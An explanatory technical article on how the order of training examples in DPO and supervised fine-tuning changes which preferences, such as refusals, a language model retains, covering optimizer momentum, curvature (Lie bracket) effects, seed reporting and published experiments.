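# How the order of training examples affects which preferences a fine-tuned language model keeps

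## How alignment fine-tuning uses its data, and where order comes in

Alignment fine-tuning adjusts a language model that can already continue text so that it behaves as its developers want, for instance by answering ordinary questions and refusing to help with a poisoning. The model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that together determine the probability of every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Fine-tuning changes these weights in many small steps. Each step uses a few examples and starts from the weights the previous step produced, so the order of the examples can affect the finished model.

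### What the examples look like

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, where each example is a prompt $x$ with a good answer $y$. Training raises the sum of $\log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ over the answer's tokens, where each term is the log-probability of a token given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. The model learns to imitate these answers, but the examples don't show what a bad answer would be.

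Preference data supplies that. A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual page for a widely used training library, has a toy case: the prompt "The sky is", with "blue" as the chosen continuation and "green" as the rejected one. In safety training the chosen response might be a refusal and the rejected one a set of working instructions. An established way to use such pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a second model (the reward model) to the pairs and then train the language model to score well on it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to drop the reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, minimises a loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}$ that takes three short steps to write down:

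$$\rho(y)=\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y),\qquad h=\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sigma(\beta h_i)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of response $y$, given the pair's prompt, under the model being trained, whose weights are $\theta$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ is therefore how much training has raised the log-probability of $y$. The positive constant $\beta$ controls how strongly training keeps the model near the reference. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The sum runs over all $N$ pairs in the dataset, and $h_i$ is the value of $h$ for pair $i$.

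The difference $h$ between the two log-ratios is the preference margin relative to the reference model: how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference did. The loss falls as $h$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues also worked out what a single update does. It pushes the log-probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down, with a strength proportional to $\sigma(-\beta h)$. At the first step the model equals its reference, so $h$ is zero and this factor is one half for every pair. Once $\beta h$ has reached 2 the factor is about 0.12, and the pair pulls roughly a quarter as hard. How hard a pair pulls therefore depends on what training did before the pair came up. (In practice, Hugging Face notes, the margin usually widens because the rejected response becomes less likely, more than because the chosen one becomes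 likelier.)

The reference model stays fixed during training. In its DPO experiments, *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computes the reference log-probabilities once, before the first update. In such a run, the order of examples can affect the result only through the model being trained and its optimizer.

### From examples to updates

A run processes its data in batches, often of 128 pairs. For each batch, it averages the loss and computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest. Each update, or gradient step, moves the weights a little in the opposite direction, and the learning rate sets how far. A schedule varies the learning rate over the run, commonly by raising it from zero during the first tenth of the steps (the warmup) and then lowering it linearly. An epoch is one pass through the whole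 training set.

Because the loss is an average over the pairs in a batch, rearranging those pairs does not change the update, apart from rounding. This holds even when the hardware cannot process the whole batch at once. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026), for example, eight processors each handle sixteen pairs, one at a time, before each weight update. In practice, order therefore means which pairs share a batch and the sequence in which the batches come.

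Fine-tuning runs commonly use AdamW, an optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight, one of past gradients and one of their squares. Together these averages are called the optimizer state. AdamW divides the first average by the square root of the second to get the step. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) derived AdamW from the older optimizer Adam in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* by shrinking the weights towards zero separately from this gradient-based step.

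Many experiments train only a small add-on to the model, called an adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and adds a product $BA$ of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes $W_0x + BAx$ and only $A$ and $B$ change. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, this cut the number of trainable weights by a factor of up to 10,000. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect at first. $A$ starts with random numbers, which makes order harder to study because each run now involves two random choices, the adapter's starting values and the sequence of the data.

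The order of training examples normally comes from a random shuffle, and an integer called the shuffle seed determines the result. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the library samples randomly by default and uses a general seed of 42 unless the user changes it. The user can also set a separate seed for data order. If they don't, the library uses the general seed, so the same number can determine both the order of the data and the adapter's random initial weights.

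### One preference pair in a real run

Olmo 3 7B Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because *Olmo 3* (2025) reports the settings for the model's DPO stage: 260,000 preference pairs, batches of 128, one epoch, a peak learning rate of $10^{-6}$, 10% warmup and linear decay. This gives about 2,031 updates. (The Olmo team also divides each log-ratio by the length of the response, which does not affect what follows.) The baselines in *GAW-PO* (2026) still use a single epoch, the same batch size and the same schedule shape.

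One pair might consist of a request for help with stalking someone, with a refusal as the chosen response. If the shuffle puts it in batch 500, the model has already had 499 updates on almost 64,000 other pairs. The training program scores both responses under the current weights, compares the scores with the reference values and computes the pair's gradient, which makes up 1/128 of the batch average. The program then updates the weights once, and this pair's contribution slightly favours the refusal. The model doesn't train on the pair again, but it goes through 1,531 more updates, computed from about 196,000 other pairs. Some raise this pair's margin further and some lower it.

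Other positions would have treated it differently. The figures below follow from the recipe, if the decay runs to zero.

| Batch containing the pair | Learning rate at that update | Updates still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ | 1,981 |
| 500 | $8.4\times10^{-7}$ | 1,531 |
| 1,900 | $0.7\times10^{-7}$ | 131 |

A preference pair in batch 1,900 gets less than a tenth of the learning rate it would have had in batch 500, but little training remains that could undo what the model learned from it. It isn't obvious which position is better for retaining the preference, and the pair's position is random. Order matters less in longer runs. With five epochs, the model sees every pair five times, and only the training after a pair's last appearance can weaken its effect without a later repeat to reinforce it.

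### What counts as an order effect

Two runs isolate an order effect if they start from the same weights and the same optimizer state, follow the same schedule, and train on the same examples the same number of times each, in different sequences. The effect is the difference between the two finished models in whatever one chooses to measure, such as a refusal rate or a preference margin. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calls this an equal-multiset contrast, a multiset being a set that counts repeats. The basic version takes two kinds of data, A and B, and a short window of $K$ steps, and compares

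$$\theta_{A^{K/2}B^{K/2}} \quad\text{with}\quad \theta_{B^{K/2}A^{K/2}},$$

the weights after all of A and then all of B, and the weights after the reverse. To keep everything else equal, Sweeney replayed the orders deterministically, bit for bit, from one saved optimizer state. Order noise is the corresponding spread over many random shuffles.

Few published comparisons are that clean. A change in the data mix can look like an order effect, but it is easy to spot. When Sweeney compares a training set that is half mathematics and half code with a 70/30 one, the average difference comes from the mix. A change in how often the model sees each pair is easier to miss. Training for five epochs instead of four causes such a change, and so does a curriculum (a planned order, usually from easy examples to hard) that draws its batches from a growing pool. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*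 (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) proposes a curriculum of this kind. The easy pairs in each stage enter the pool first, so they have more chances to be drawn.

Initial weights are a less obvious confounder. Kumar and colleagues trained with seeds 42, 43 and 44, and each seed set both the adapter's random initial weights and the order of the examples. The spread across the three runs measures how much their results vary, but not how much of that variation is due to order. To isolate the effect of order, they would have to use separate seeds, keeping the one for the initial weights fixed while varying the one for order.

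When a model is trained in stages, the effect of order can be hard to isolate. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained a model on two preference objectives one after the other, in both orders. On their helpfulness and harmlessness data, the harmlessness margin (multiplied by $\beta$ and measured against the base model) finished at 0.707 when harmlessness came first and at 0.609 when it came second. But each stage used its own starting model as the DPO reference, so swapping the stages changed the loss function as well as the order.

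The order of examples inside a prompt is a separate matter, because a prompt doesn't change a model's weights. Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, found that the last examples in a prompt influence most of the models they tested more than earlier ones do.

### The hidden-variable argument

Suppose two teams train the same model on the same data with the same method and get different refusal rates. They will look for the cause in the code, the hardware or the evaluation. If the real cause was the shuffle, order is a hidden variable in their results. The case for thinking that this happens rests on three premises:

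1. Order changes the trained model.
2. The change can be large enough to alter safety behaviour.
3. Researchers usually neither control the order nor record it.

The least contentious of these claims is that order changes the model at all, since each gradient depends on the weights at the moment of the update. A tiny difference in the weights would not matter by itself, though. The argument holds only if the difference changes the model's behaviour, and showing that requires measuring safety results across repeated runs.

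Papers vary in how carefully they handle and report random seeds. The table of DPO settings in *Olmo 3* lists even the number of processors but no shuffle seed. In *The learner who does not learn* (2026), a study of language models as tutors, the researchers acknowledge that they did not fix the training seed and trained each condition only once, so they cannot estimate variation between runs. A lucky run is unlikely to explain their main finding, a collapse in 100% of cases, but hidden variation is a much greater threat to close comparisons. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) cites Bethard's 2022 analysis of 85 language-processing papers, in which more than half showed potential misuse of random seeds and 24 used a single fixed seed. That analysis covers seeds of every kind, so it is only indirect evidence about data order. Some work is more careful. *The Shape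 of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* gives its seeds, 42 for supervised fine-tuning and 8 for DPO. The Olmo team ran one stage of the 32-billion-parameter model's earlier training twice, with different data-order seeds, and averaged the resulting weights.

A published seed is not enough to reproduce a training run. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that training did not repeat bit for bit at a fixed seed unless a special deterministic mode was switched on. The order also depends on the dataset. If one example is removed, the same seed will generally produce a quite different permutation, so two teams that both report "seed 42" on slightly different data have not held the order constant.

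Shuffling the training examples prevents any kind of example from having a systematic advantage across many runs, because every example has the same chance of every position. But a developer who trains one model gets only one shuffle, and that particular order can still affect the result. The common reply that order can't matter because everybody shuffles overlooks this variance between runs. In *Order of fine tuning*, an undated thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a newcomer asks whether the arrangement of the training file affects the model, and is told that the service shuffles the examples repeatedly, so their order "shouldn't make a difference". That is sensible advice for someone arranging a file, but it doesn't show that the trained model is unaffected by the order in which it saw the examples.

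The more pairs teach a preference, the more evenly a shuffle tends to spread them through training. If 10,000 of Olmo's 260,000 pairs taught a broad habit, their average position would typically vary by only about six updates out of 2,031 from one shuffle to the next. If only five pairs taught the model to refuse a narrow kind of request, all five would land in the first half of the run in about one shuffle out of 32, and none would land in the last tenth in more than half of shuffles.

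Sweeney measured how often such luck reverses a comparison. The test of the two mathematics-and-code mixes used a model with one billion parameters and 25 shuffle seeds for each mix. Comparing one shuffle of each mix favored the wrong mix between 16.5% and 43.7% of the time, depending on the learning rate. The true differences in loss were only one or two thousandths, and the data had nothing to do with refusals, so the result applies to close comparisons and leaves open whether the same holds for safety. Using the same seed throughout would not have helped because, as Sweeney points out, it makes a comparison reproducible without showing how much another shuffle would have changed it.

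The forum answer's one good point is that training goes through the data "over and over". Reshuffling independently for each epoch can average out part of the order effect, so a run of many epochs has some protection. Olmo's DPO stage makes a single pass, so it doesn't get this protection.

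## Why swapping two updates gives a different model

An update on one preference pair also changes how the model handles other pairs. Most of this interference is the same whichever pair comes first. A short calculation gives separate formulas for the interference and the order effect.

### What one update does to another example

Let $L_A(\theta)$ be the loss on a batch A at weights $\theta$, let $g_A$ be its gradient, and define $L_B$ and $g_B$ in the same way for a batch B. A plain gradient step on B moves the weights by $-\eta g_B$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on A changes by

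$$L_A(\theta-\eta g_B)-L_A(\theta)=-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B+O(\eta^2).$$

The inner product $g_A\cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. $O(\eta^2)$ stands for the remaining terms, which shrink at least as fast as $\eta^2$. When the inner product is positive, training on B also lowers the loss on A. This would probably happen with two refusals of similar poisoning requests. When it is negative, the step on B undoes some of what the model learned from A. A pair that teaches the model to refuse "how do I kill my neighbour" could conflict with one that rewards a helpful answer to "how do I kill a frozen program", since the prompts share most of their words.

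To first order, a step on A changes the loss on B by $-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$, and a step on B changes the loss on A by the same amount. The two steps together move the weights by $-\eta(g_A+g_B)$ in either order. At this level of accuracy, the batches can interfere with each other, but their order doesn't affect the final model.

### Where the order comes in

The calculation so far treats both gradients as fixed, but the second step uses a gradient computed after the first step has moved the weights. If that movement is small, multiplying it by $H_B$, the Hessian of $L_B$, gives the resulting change in B's gradient. The Hessian is the table of the loss's second derivatives, with one row and one column for every weight. Where the loss surface has a constant slope, the Hessian is zero and the gradient stays the same. Where the surface curves sharply, a small movement changes the gradient a lot.

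Start at $\theta_0$, with all gradients and Hessians taken there unless marked otherwise, and train on A first:

$$\theta_A=\theta_0-\eta g_A.$$

At the new weights, B's gradient is

$$g_B(\theta_A)=g_B-\eta H_B g_A+O(\eta^2).$$

A step along this gradient leads to

$$\theta_{AB}=\theta_A-\eta g_B(\theta_A)=\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Bg_A+O(\eta^3).$$

Exchanging the letters gives the endpoint of the opposite order:

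$$\theta_{BA}=\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)+\eta^2H_Ag_B+O(\eta^3).$$

The first-order parts cancel in the difference:

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}=\eta^2\,(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)+O(\eta^3).$$

The expression in brackets is the Lie bracket of the two gradient fields, a standard measure in geometry of how much the result of two movements depends on their order. Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, derived it as a correction term for training on one task after another and conjectured a link to catastrophic forgetting. The approximation is good at small learning rates. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, took single steps in both orders on small image networks and measured a gap within about 1% of the formula for learning rates up to 0.01.

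Because of the factor $\eta^2$, halving the learning rate cuts the gap from one swap to a quarter. (This holds for plain gradient steps. With AdamW, whose running averages carry over between steps, the effect of reordering is proportional to $\eta$ itself, as Sweeney notes in *Commutator Memory* (2026).)

The order of two updates can matter even when their gradients are orthogonal. Take two weights $x$ and $y$, both starting at zero, with losses $L_A=-x$ and $L_B=-y+xy$. The gradients at the start are $(-1,0)$ and $(0,-1)$, which are orthogonal. With steps of size $\eta$, training on A then B ends at $(\eta,\ \eta-\eta^2)$, while B then A ends at $(\eta,\eta)$. The results differ because the step on A changes $x$, which changes the slope of B's loss in the $y$ direction. The nearly orthogonal gradients that researchers have measured in sequential DPO are evidence of weak first-order interference,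 but they don't show whether order matters.

### An example small enough to compute by hand

Let the model have a single weight $\theta$, starting at 0, with

$$L_A=\tfrac12(\theta-1)^2,\qquad L_B=\tfrac12(\theta+1)^2,\qquad \eta=0.1.$$

Training on A pulls the weight towards $+1$, and training on B pulls it towards $-1$. The gradients at the start are $-1$ and $+1$, and both Hessians equal 1. A step on A moves the weight to 0.1. B's gradient has risen from 1 to 1.1 there, so the step on B overshoots the starting point and ends at $-0.01$. The opposite order ends at $+0.01$. The formula gives $0.1^2\times(-1-1)=-0.02$ for the difference, which is exact because the third derivatives of these losses are zero.

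A gap of 0.02 looks harmless. It gets much larger when the run groups its steps into blocks.

| Forty steps, half on A and half on B | Final $\theta$ | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A, then all of B | −0.77 | 1.57 | 0.03 |
| All of B, then all of A | +0.77 | 0.03 | 1.57 |
| Strict alternation, ending on B | −0.05 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Strict alternation, ending on A | +0.05 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

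After twenty steps on A, the weight is 0.88 and the loss on A is almost zero. Twenty steps on B then nearly overwrite what the model learned from A, and the loss on A ends at three times its starting value of 0.5. Alternating between A and B leaves the weight close to zero, the compromise between the two, with a small bias towards whichever example came last. Random shuffles of the same forty steps give final weights between these extremes. These weights average zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.17, which is this toy model's order noise.

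The difference grows because reversing the whole order takes many swaps. To turn "all A, then all B" into "all B, then all A", each of the twenty A steps has to pass each of the twenty B steps, which takes 400 swaps of neighbouring steps. If every swap moved the endpoint by 0.02, the two orders would end 8 apart. They actually end 1.54 apart, because every later step multiplies an existing difference by 0.9, leaving only 12% of it after twenty steps. Continued training shrinks the effect of an early swap just as it shrinks the effect of what the model learned early on. In a network with many weights, these effects shrink quickly only along directions in which the loss curves strongly.

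### How an update on one response reaches other responses

A language model does not have one weight and two targets, and the inner product $g_A\cdot g_B$ hides much of what happens when it learns a response. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, took it apart. They asked how one gradient step on a prompt $x_u$ with response $y_u$ changes the model's log-probabilities on another prompt $x_o$. A model first gives each token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities. For a one-token response the change is

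$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x_o)=-\eta\;\mathcal{A}(x_o)\;\mathcal{K}(x_o,x_u)\;\mathcal{G}(x_u,y_u)+O(\eta^2).$$

The terms are easiest to read from right to left. $\mathcal{G}$ is the residual, the model's predicted probabilities minus the target, which shrinks as the model learns the example. $\mathcal{K}$, the empirical neural tangent kernel, multiplies the gradients of the logits on the two inputs, so it is large when the same weights strongly affect the model's output on both. $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probability. For any one token, the product is $\eta$ times the inner product of the two loss gradients. This is the interference formula again, with the sign reversed because the loss is minus the log-probability.

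All three factors depend on the current weights, so the effect of an update depends on which updates came before it. Ren and Sutherland assume that the relative influence of one example on others stays fairly stable during fine-tuning, which they checked experimentally. To the extent that this holds, much of the order effect comes from the probabilities and the residual. If the model has already been trained on several refusals of one kind, it gives the next such refusal a higher probability, so the residual is smaller and the update is weaker. In DPO the residual also includes the factor described earlier, which falls as the preference margin grows.

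To measure how updates affect other responses, Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 examples from public preference datasets. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked many other responses, including paraphrases, answers to different questions and scrambled words. During supervised fine-tuning, paraphrases of the good answer gained probability at first and lost it later. The good answer to a different training question kept gaining probability, although it was wrong for the prompt, and they suggest that this contributes to some hallucinations. During DPO, paraphrases of rejected responses lost probability faster than paraphrases of chosen ones, so an update on one preference pair also affects wordings that the model never trains on.

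DPO also had the unwelcome effect of making nearly every response Ren and Sutherland tracked less likely, including the chosen one. Since probabilities must sum to one, other responses had to become more likely. They explain this by what they call the squeezing effect, in which pushing down a response that is already unlikely moves probability to whatever the model already favoured most.

A softmax example shows how this can happen. Suppose three possible tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a step of size one on the logits pushes the third down. The new probabilities are about 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than 0.01, while the middle token, which the loss did not target, lost more than half its probability to the most likely token. Ren and Sutherland prove that, for a simple classifier, such a step lowers the probability of the rejected option and raises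 that of the most likely other option. The remaining options tend to fall too, especially when the model is very confident and the rejected option is very unlikely, but this is not guaranteed.

DPO also pushes the chosen response up, which can offset the squeeze. If both responses were single tokens after the same prompt and the step acted directly on the logits, the two pushes' effects on the other tokens' logits would cancel exactly, and the chosen token would become more likely. Real responses diverge after a few tokens. From then on the two pushes act in different contexts and cancel only partly, so the strength of the squeeze in practice has to be measured. Ren and Sutherland tracked the most likely token at each position of the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs of DPO, a steeper rise than supervised fine-tuning had produced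 for the good answers themselves (−130 to −90). *Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (2025) found the same pattern for programming answers. According to *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the squeeze arises because pushing rejected responses down makes the residual grow fastest along the Hessian's directions of strongest curvature.

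Earlier training determines how likely a DPO pair's rejected response is when the pair comes up, and therefore affects how much damage the pair does. To reduce this damage, Ren and Sutherland ran supervised fine-tuning on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO, so that the rejected ones would no longer be improbable. Before DPO, the resulting model won 47% of comparisons against the ordinary one, with ChatGPT as the judge. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69%, or 60% with Claude as the judge. This is not a pure order effect, because the first stage contained extra data, but it shows that the same DPO data can have quite different results depending on the training that came before.

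### Predicting the better of two orders

If the bracket governs the order effect, it should be possible to compute it before training and choose the better order. Sweeney (2026), in *The Geometry of Sequential Learning*, built a planner on this idea. It takes two sources of training data, A and B, and a target E on which the developer wants a low loss. Multiplying the bracket by the target's gradient gives the predicted difference:

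$$L_E(\theta_{AB})-L_E(\theta_{BA})=\eta^2\,g_E\cdot(H_Bg_A-H_Ag_B)+O(\eta^3).$$

A negative value means that A should come first. For better accuracy, Sweeney computes $g_E$ at $\theta_0-\eta(g_A+g_B)$, the point that both sequences reach to first order. The program computes the product of the Hessian and a gradient directly, without building the Hessian, which would have $10^{18}$ entries for a billion weights. This takes about twice as much computation as an ordinary gradient.

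The DPO test used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, and treated the sources within UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, as separate domains. Each case had two sources to train on and a third as the target. Sweeney ran both orders with the same minibatches and compared the losses on held-out target data. With one step on each source, the planner chose the better order in 352 of 356 cases (98.9%), compared with the half expected by chance. With twenty steps on each source, and the prediction still computed only once at the start, it was right in 257 cases (72.2%).

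A longer series of tests, on ordinary next-token training with Llama-3.2-1B, shows the decline in more detail.

| Steps on each source | DPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Next-token training, Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.9% | 93.0% |
| 5 | not tested | 94.3% |
| 10 | not tested | 89.4% |
| 20 | 72.2% | 81.5% |
| 50 | not tested | 65.3% |

The curvature terms are worth the extra computation. On Llama, with one step on each source, the bracket was right 93.6% of the time. A rule that needs less computation, which ends on the source whose gradient is closer in direction to the target's, was right 77.5% of the time on the same cases. Pairwise scores can also be combined to order more than two sources. With three sources and six possible orders, they identified the best order in 87.5% of trials.

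The headline figure comes from a narrow set of tests. In the main language-model experiments, including the DPO one, only two weight matrices in the final layer changed, about 1–2% of the parameters. When Sweeney trained the same two matrices in each of Llama's last eight layers, accuracy was 80.9%. The updates were also plain gradient steps. With AdamW, which most fine-tuning uses, the unmodified planner's accuracy was close to chance, between 46.7% and 57.1% depending on the number of steps. Correctly predicting the sign of the difference between two orders also doesn't mean the difference is large. In Sweeney's sweep over learning rates, the two orders left Llama-3.2-1B with target losses that differed by an average of 0.0003 at a rate of 0.001. Nor does a lower DPO loss on a held-out source establish that the model's refusal rate changed.

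Rukhovich, Podolskiy and Piontkovskaya (2025), in *Commute Your Domains*, had already multiplied the bracket by a target gradient and tested the result over a much longer stretch of training. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model on equal parts English and Russian. From each of four points in that run, they trained for 4,000 steps with extra English and then 4,000 with extra Russian, or the reverse, keeping the total amount of each language fixed. The model generally ended up better in the language it saw more of at the end and worse in the other. Loss changed by about 0.004 to 0.035. The bracket correctly predicted the direction of change at three of the four starting points, but it estimated the size poorly. They say the likely reasons are that they trained with Adam, their gradient estimates were noisy, and they applied a calculation about infinitesimal steps to 8,000 training steps.

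Their theory also complicates the case for mixing. Wherever the bracket has a nonzero product with the target's gradient, some local rearrangement improves on an even mixture, so the best schedule at that moment trains on one domain alone. In the two-quadratics example, with the sum of both losses as the target, that product is zero at the compromise point, so mixing is fine there. If a developer cares more about refusals than about the other data, the product may be nonzero, and mixing may not be the best choice.

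### What two steps can reveal about a whole run

The formula describes two small steps from one point, but a fine-tuning run takes hundreds or thousands. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile*, measured how soon order begins to matter as the steps get larger. They trained adapters on a mixture of five language tasks, then took one step on each of two tasks in both orders and divided the gap between the endpoints by the distance travelled. On seven models of up to 7 billion parameters, the measured gap matched the bracket almost perfectly when both used the same minibatches (median ratio 1.002). The learning rate at which the gap reached 10% of the distance travelled ranged from $1.7\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-2}$. Within a single model, sensitivity to order differed by up to 15 times between pairs of tasks. When they trained all the weights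 of three smaller models instead of an adapter, sensitivity was typically four times as high, and in one case 60 times. So no single learning rate is safe for every pair of datasets, and results from adapters may understate the effect in full fine-tuning.

The bracket predicted the gap poorly when it was estimated from a different sample. In a preregistered test on four further models, Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko estimated the bracket from one sample of each task, trained on a second and evaluated on a third. The median cosine between the predicted and actual direction of the gap was 0.043, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. With a shared sample it was 0.9987. In 73 of 120 cases the required step size fell outside the range they had declared in advance, so the test was not a clean refutation. It still casts some doubt on how well Sweeney's 98.9% would hold for a planner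 that sees one sample of each dataset and then trains on the rest. Sweeney's pilot runs for DPO had a mean cosine of 0.999, close to the shared-sample figure.

When the batch changes, the weights may move in a different direction, but the order effect still seems to fall on mostly the same output tokens. In *Commutator Memory*, Sweeney translated the bracket into effects on individual tokens and listed the twenty most affected. Brackets computed from separate batches of the same sources shared most of that list, well above the overlap for random directions. Sweeney also found that the bracket's trace in the weights fades with further training, as it does in the toy example.

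Kwapong tested whether the local effect of order predicts the long-run effect, using small image classifiers. Each network learned task A and then task B over hundreds of plain gradient steps, and a second run reversed the tasks. The damage to A from learning B afterwards was almost identical to the difference in A's loss between the two orders. Kwapong acknowledges that this is nearly true by construction, because a network that learns A last ends close to its best on A. A more informative test used the size of the bracket in the first twenty steps on B to rank the runs by their final gap. The rank correlations were between 0.68 and 0.83 when the network had learned A well, but fell to 0.03 and 0.29 when it had only half learned A, reaching 78% accuracy.

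Kwapong traced much of this failure to the slope of A's loss. After thorough training, A's loss is near a minimum and its gradient is close to zero, so later updates do harm mainly through curvature, which the bracket captures. A half-learned task still has a large gradient, so later updates can raise or lower its loss through the first-order term $-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$. In a single-epoch DPO run such as Olmo's, each preference pair gets one update, so its preference is probably closer to the half-learned case unless the model has already learned it from similar pairs. Whether that preference survives will depend heavily on the inner products between the pair's gradient and those of later batches.

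## How the optimizer gives examples different weight by position

AdamW steps along a running average of past gradients, so how far a gradient moves the final weights can depend on when it occurs in the run. As a result, reordering examples has an effect proportional to the learning rate $\eta$ with AdamW, rather than to $\eta^2$ as with plain gradient descent, at least over a short stretch of training.

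### Where a training run keeps its history

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks*, survey how earlier training steps influence later ones. Three of these influences can carry information about the order of the examples. The optimizer state summarises past gradients. The data sampler, which draws the batches, records which examples it has already used in the current epoch. The path through weight space also matters, even without a stored record, because curvature makes each gradient depend on earlier steps.

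These influences last for different lengths of time. In a running average with decay factor $\beta$, a gradient's share halves every $\log 0.5/\log\beta$ steps. This half-life is 6.6 steps for $\beta=0.9$, the usual setting for AdamW's average of gradients, and 693 steps for 0.999, a common setting for its average of squares. A sampler that reshuffles the data starts a new record each epoch. The path's influence has no fixed lifetime, and an experimenter cannot remove it by clearing a buffer.

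Sevetlidis and Pavlidis add that researchers often don't report whether they reset momentum between training phases. Anyone repeating a DPO stage that follows supervised fine-tuning would need to know this and the shuffle seed.

### How momentum weights a gradient

Momentum is the simplest case. The optimizer keeps a buffer $m$, mixes each new gradient into it, and steps along the buffer:

$$m_t=\beta m_{t-1}+(1-\beta)g_t,\qquad \theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta m_t.$$

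With $\beta=0.9$, a new gradient enters at a tenth of its strength. The next step applies another 0.09 of it, the one after that 0.081, and so on. By the end of a window of $K$ steps, the optimizer has applied the following share of the gradient from step $r$:

$$(1-\beta)\sum_{t=r}^{K}\beta^{\,t-r}=1-\beta^{K-r+1}.$$

For a window of 16 steps this gives:

| Step | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
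| Share applied by the end of step 16 | 0.815 | 0.746 | 0.613 | 0.410 | 0.100 |

The last gradient counts for so little only because nine tenths of it is still in the buffer when the measurement stops.

Sweeney built the first-order theory on these weights. When the learning rate is very small, the model's parameters hardly move within the window, so each batch's gradient is nearly the same wherever the batch falls in the order. Plain gradient descent gives every gradient a weight of one, so order matters only through the curvature term (the Lie bracket). Momentum gives the gradients unequal weights, so changing the order also changes their weighted sum.

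Suppose the window has eight steps on data A and eight on data B. The block that comes first gets a total weight of 5.79 and the block that comes second gets 2.87, so

$$\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\approx 2.92\,\eta\,(g_B-g_A).$$

The earlier block counts twice as much as the later one. Forgetting would favor the later block, so this holds only when the learning rate is low enough and the window short enough for forgetting to be negligible.

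AdamW divides the buffer by the square root of the average squared gradient, which Sweeney holds fixed within the window to get a simple formula. It also scales the buffer up early in a run to correct for its starting value of zero. This correction is negligible after 100 steps, and the shares then match those in the table to three decimals. At the start of a fresh run, with a constant learning rate and a fixed divisor, the first gradient would eventually get about three times the usual weight. Warmup largely cancels this effect because the learning rate starts close to zero.

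### Testing the scaling law

If the gap between two orders is proportional to $\eta$, the variance over many orders is proportional to $\eta^2$, and a plot of log variance against log learning rate has a slope of 2. If the gap is proportional to $\eta^2$, the slope is 4. To measure the slope, Sweeney trained a LoRA adapter for Pythia-1B, a small open language model, on a mixture of mathematics and code. After a warm-up, Sweeney replayed the same set of 16-step orders from one saved state at several learning rates.

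The table shows these variance slopes next to slopes for the average gap between A-then-B and B-then-A. The gap slopes come from separate Pythia-1B experiments with several pairs of data sources.

| Optimizer | Slope of the average gap (theory) | Slope of the variance (theory) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1.99 (2) | 4.00 (4) |
| Momentum, fixed $\beta$ | 1.00 (1) | 2.00 (2) |
| AdamW | 0.91 (1) | 1.83 (2) |

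Plain descent and momentum differ only in the buffer, so the buffer alone is enough to change the exponent. The average gap on Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern, with slopes of 1.96 for plain descent and 0.92 for AdamW. In a wider sweep, where each learning rate had its own warm-up, AdamW's variance slope was only 1.20. Different learning rates had brought the model to different states, and correcting for this raised the slope to 1.86.

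The positional weights also predicted which orders would end high or low. Across four AdamW set-ups, each tested with 64 orders, the correlation between predicted and measured results ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. However, the measured differences were only 62–80% as large as predicted.

As a further control, Sweeney tied the optimizer's memory to the learning rate by setting $\beta=e^{-a\eta}$, with $a$ about 52, so that halving the learning rate doubles the number of steps over which the buffer averages. This "clock matching" restored the slopes of plain descent (1.96 for the average gap and 3.94 for the variance). That is good evidence that the first-order effect is caused by memory that spans a fixed number of steps.

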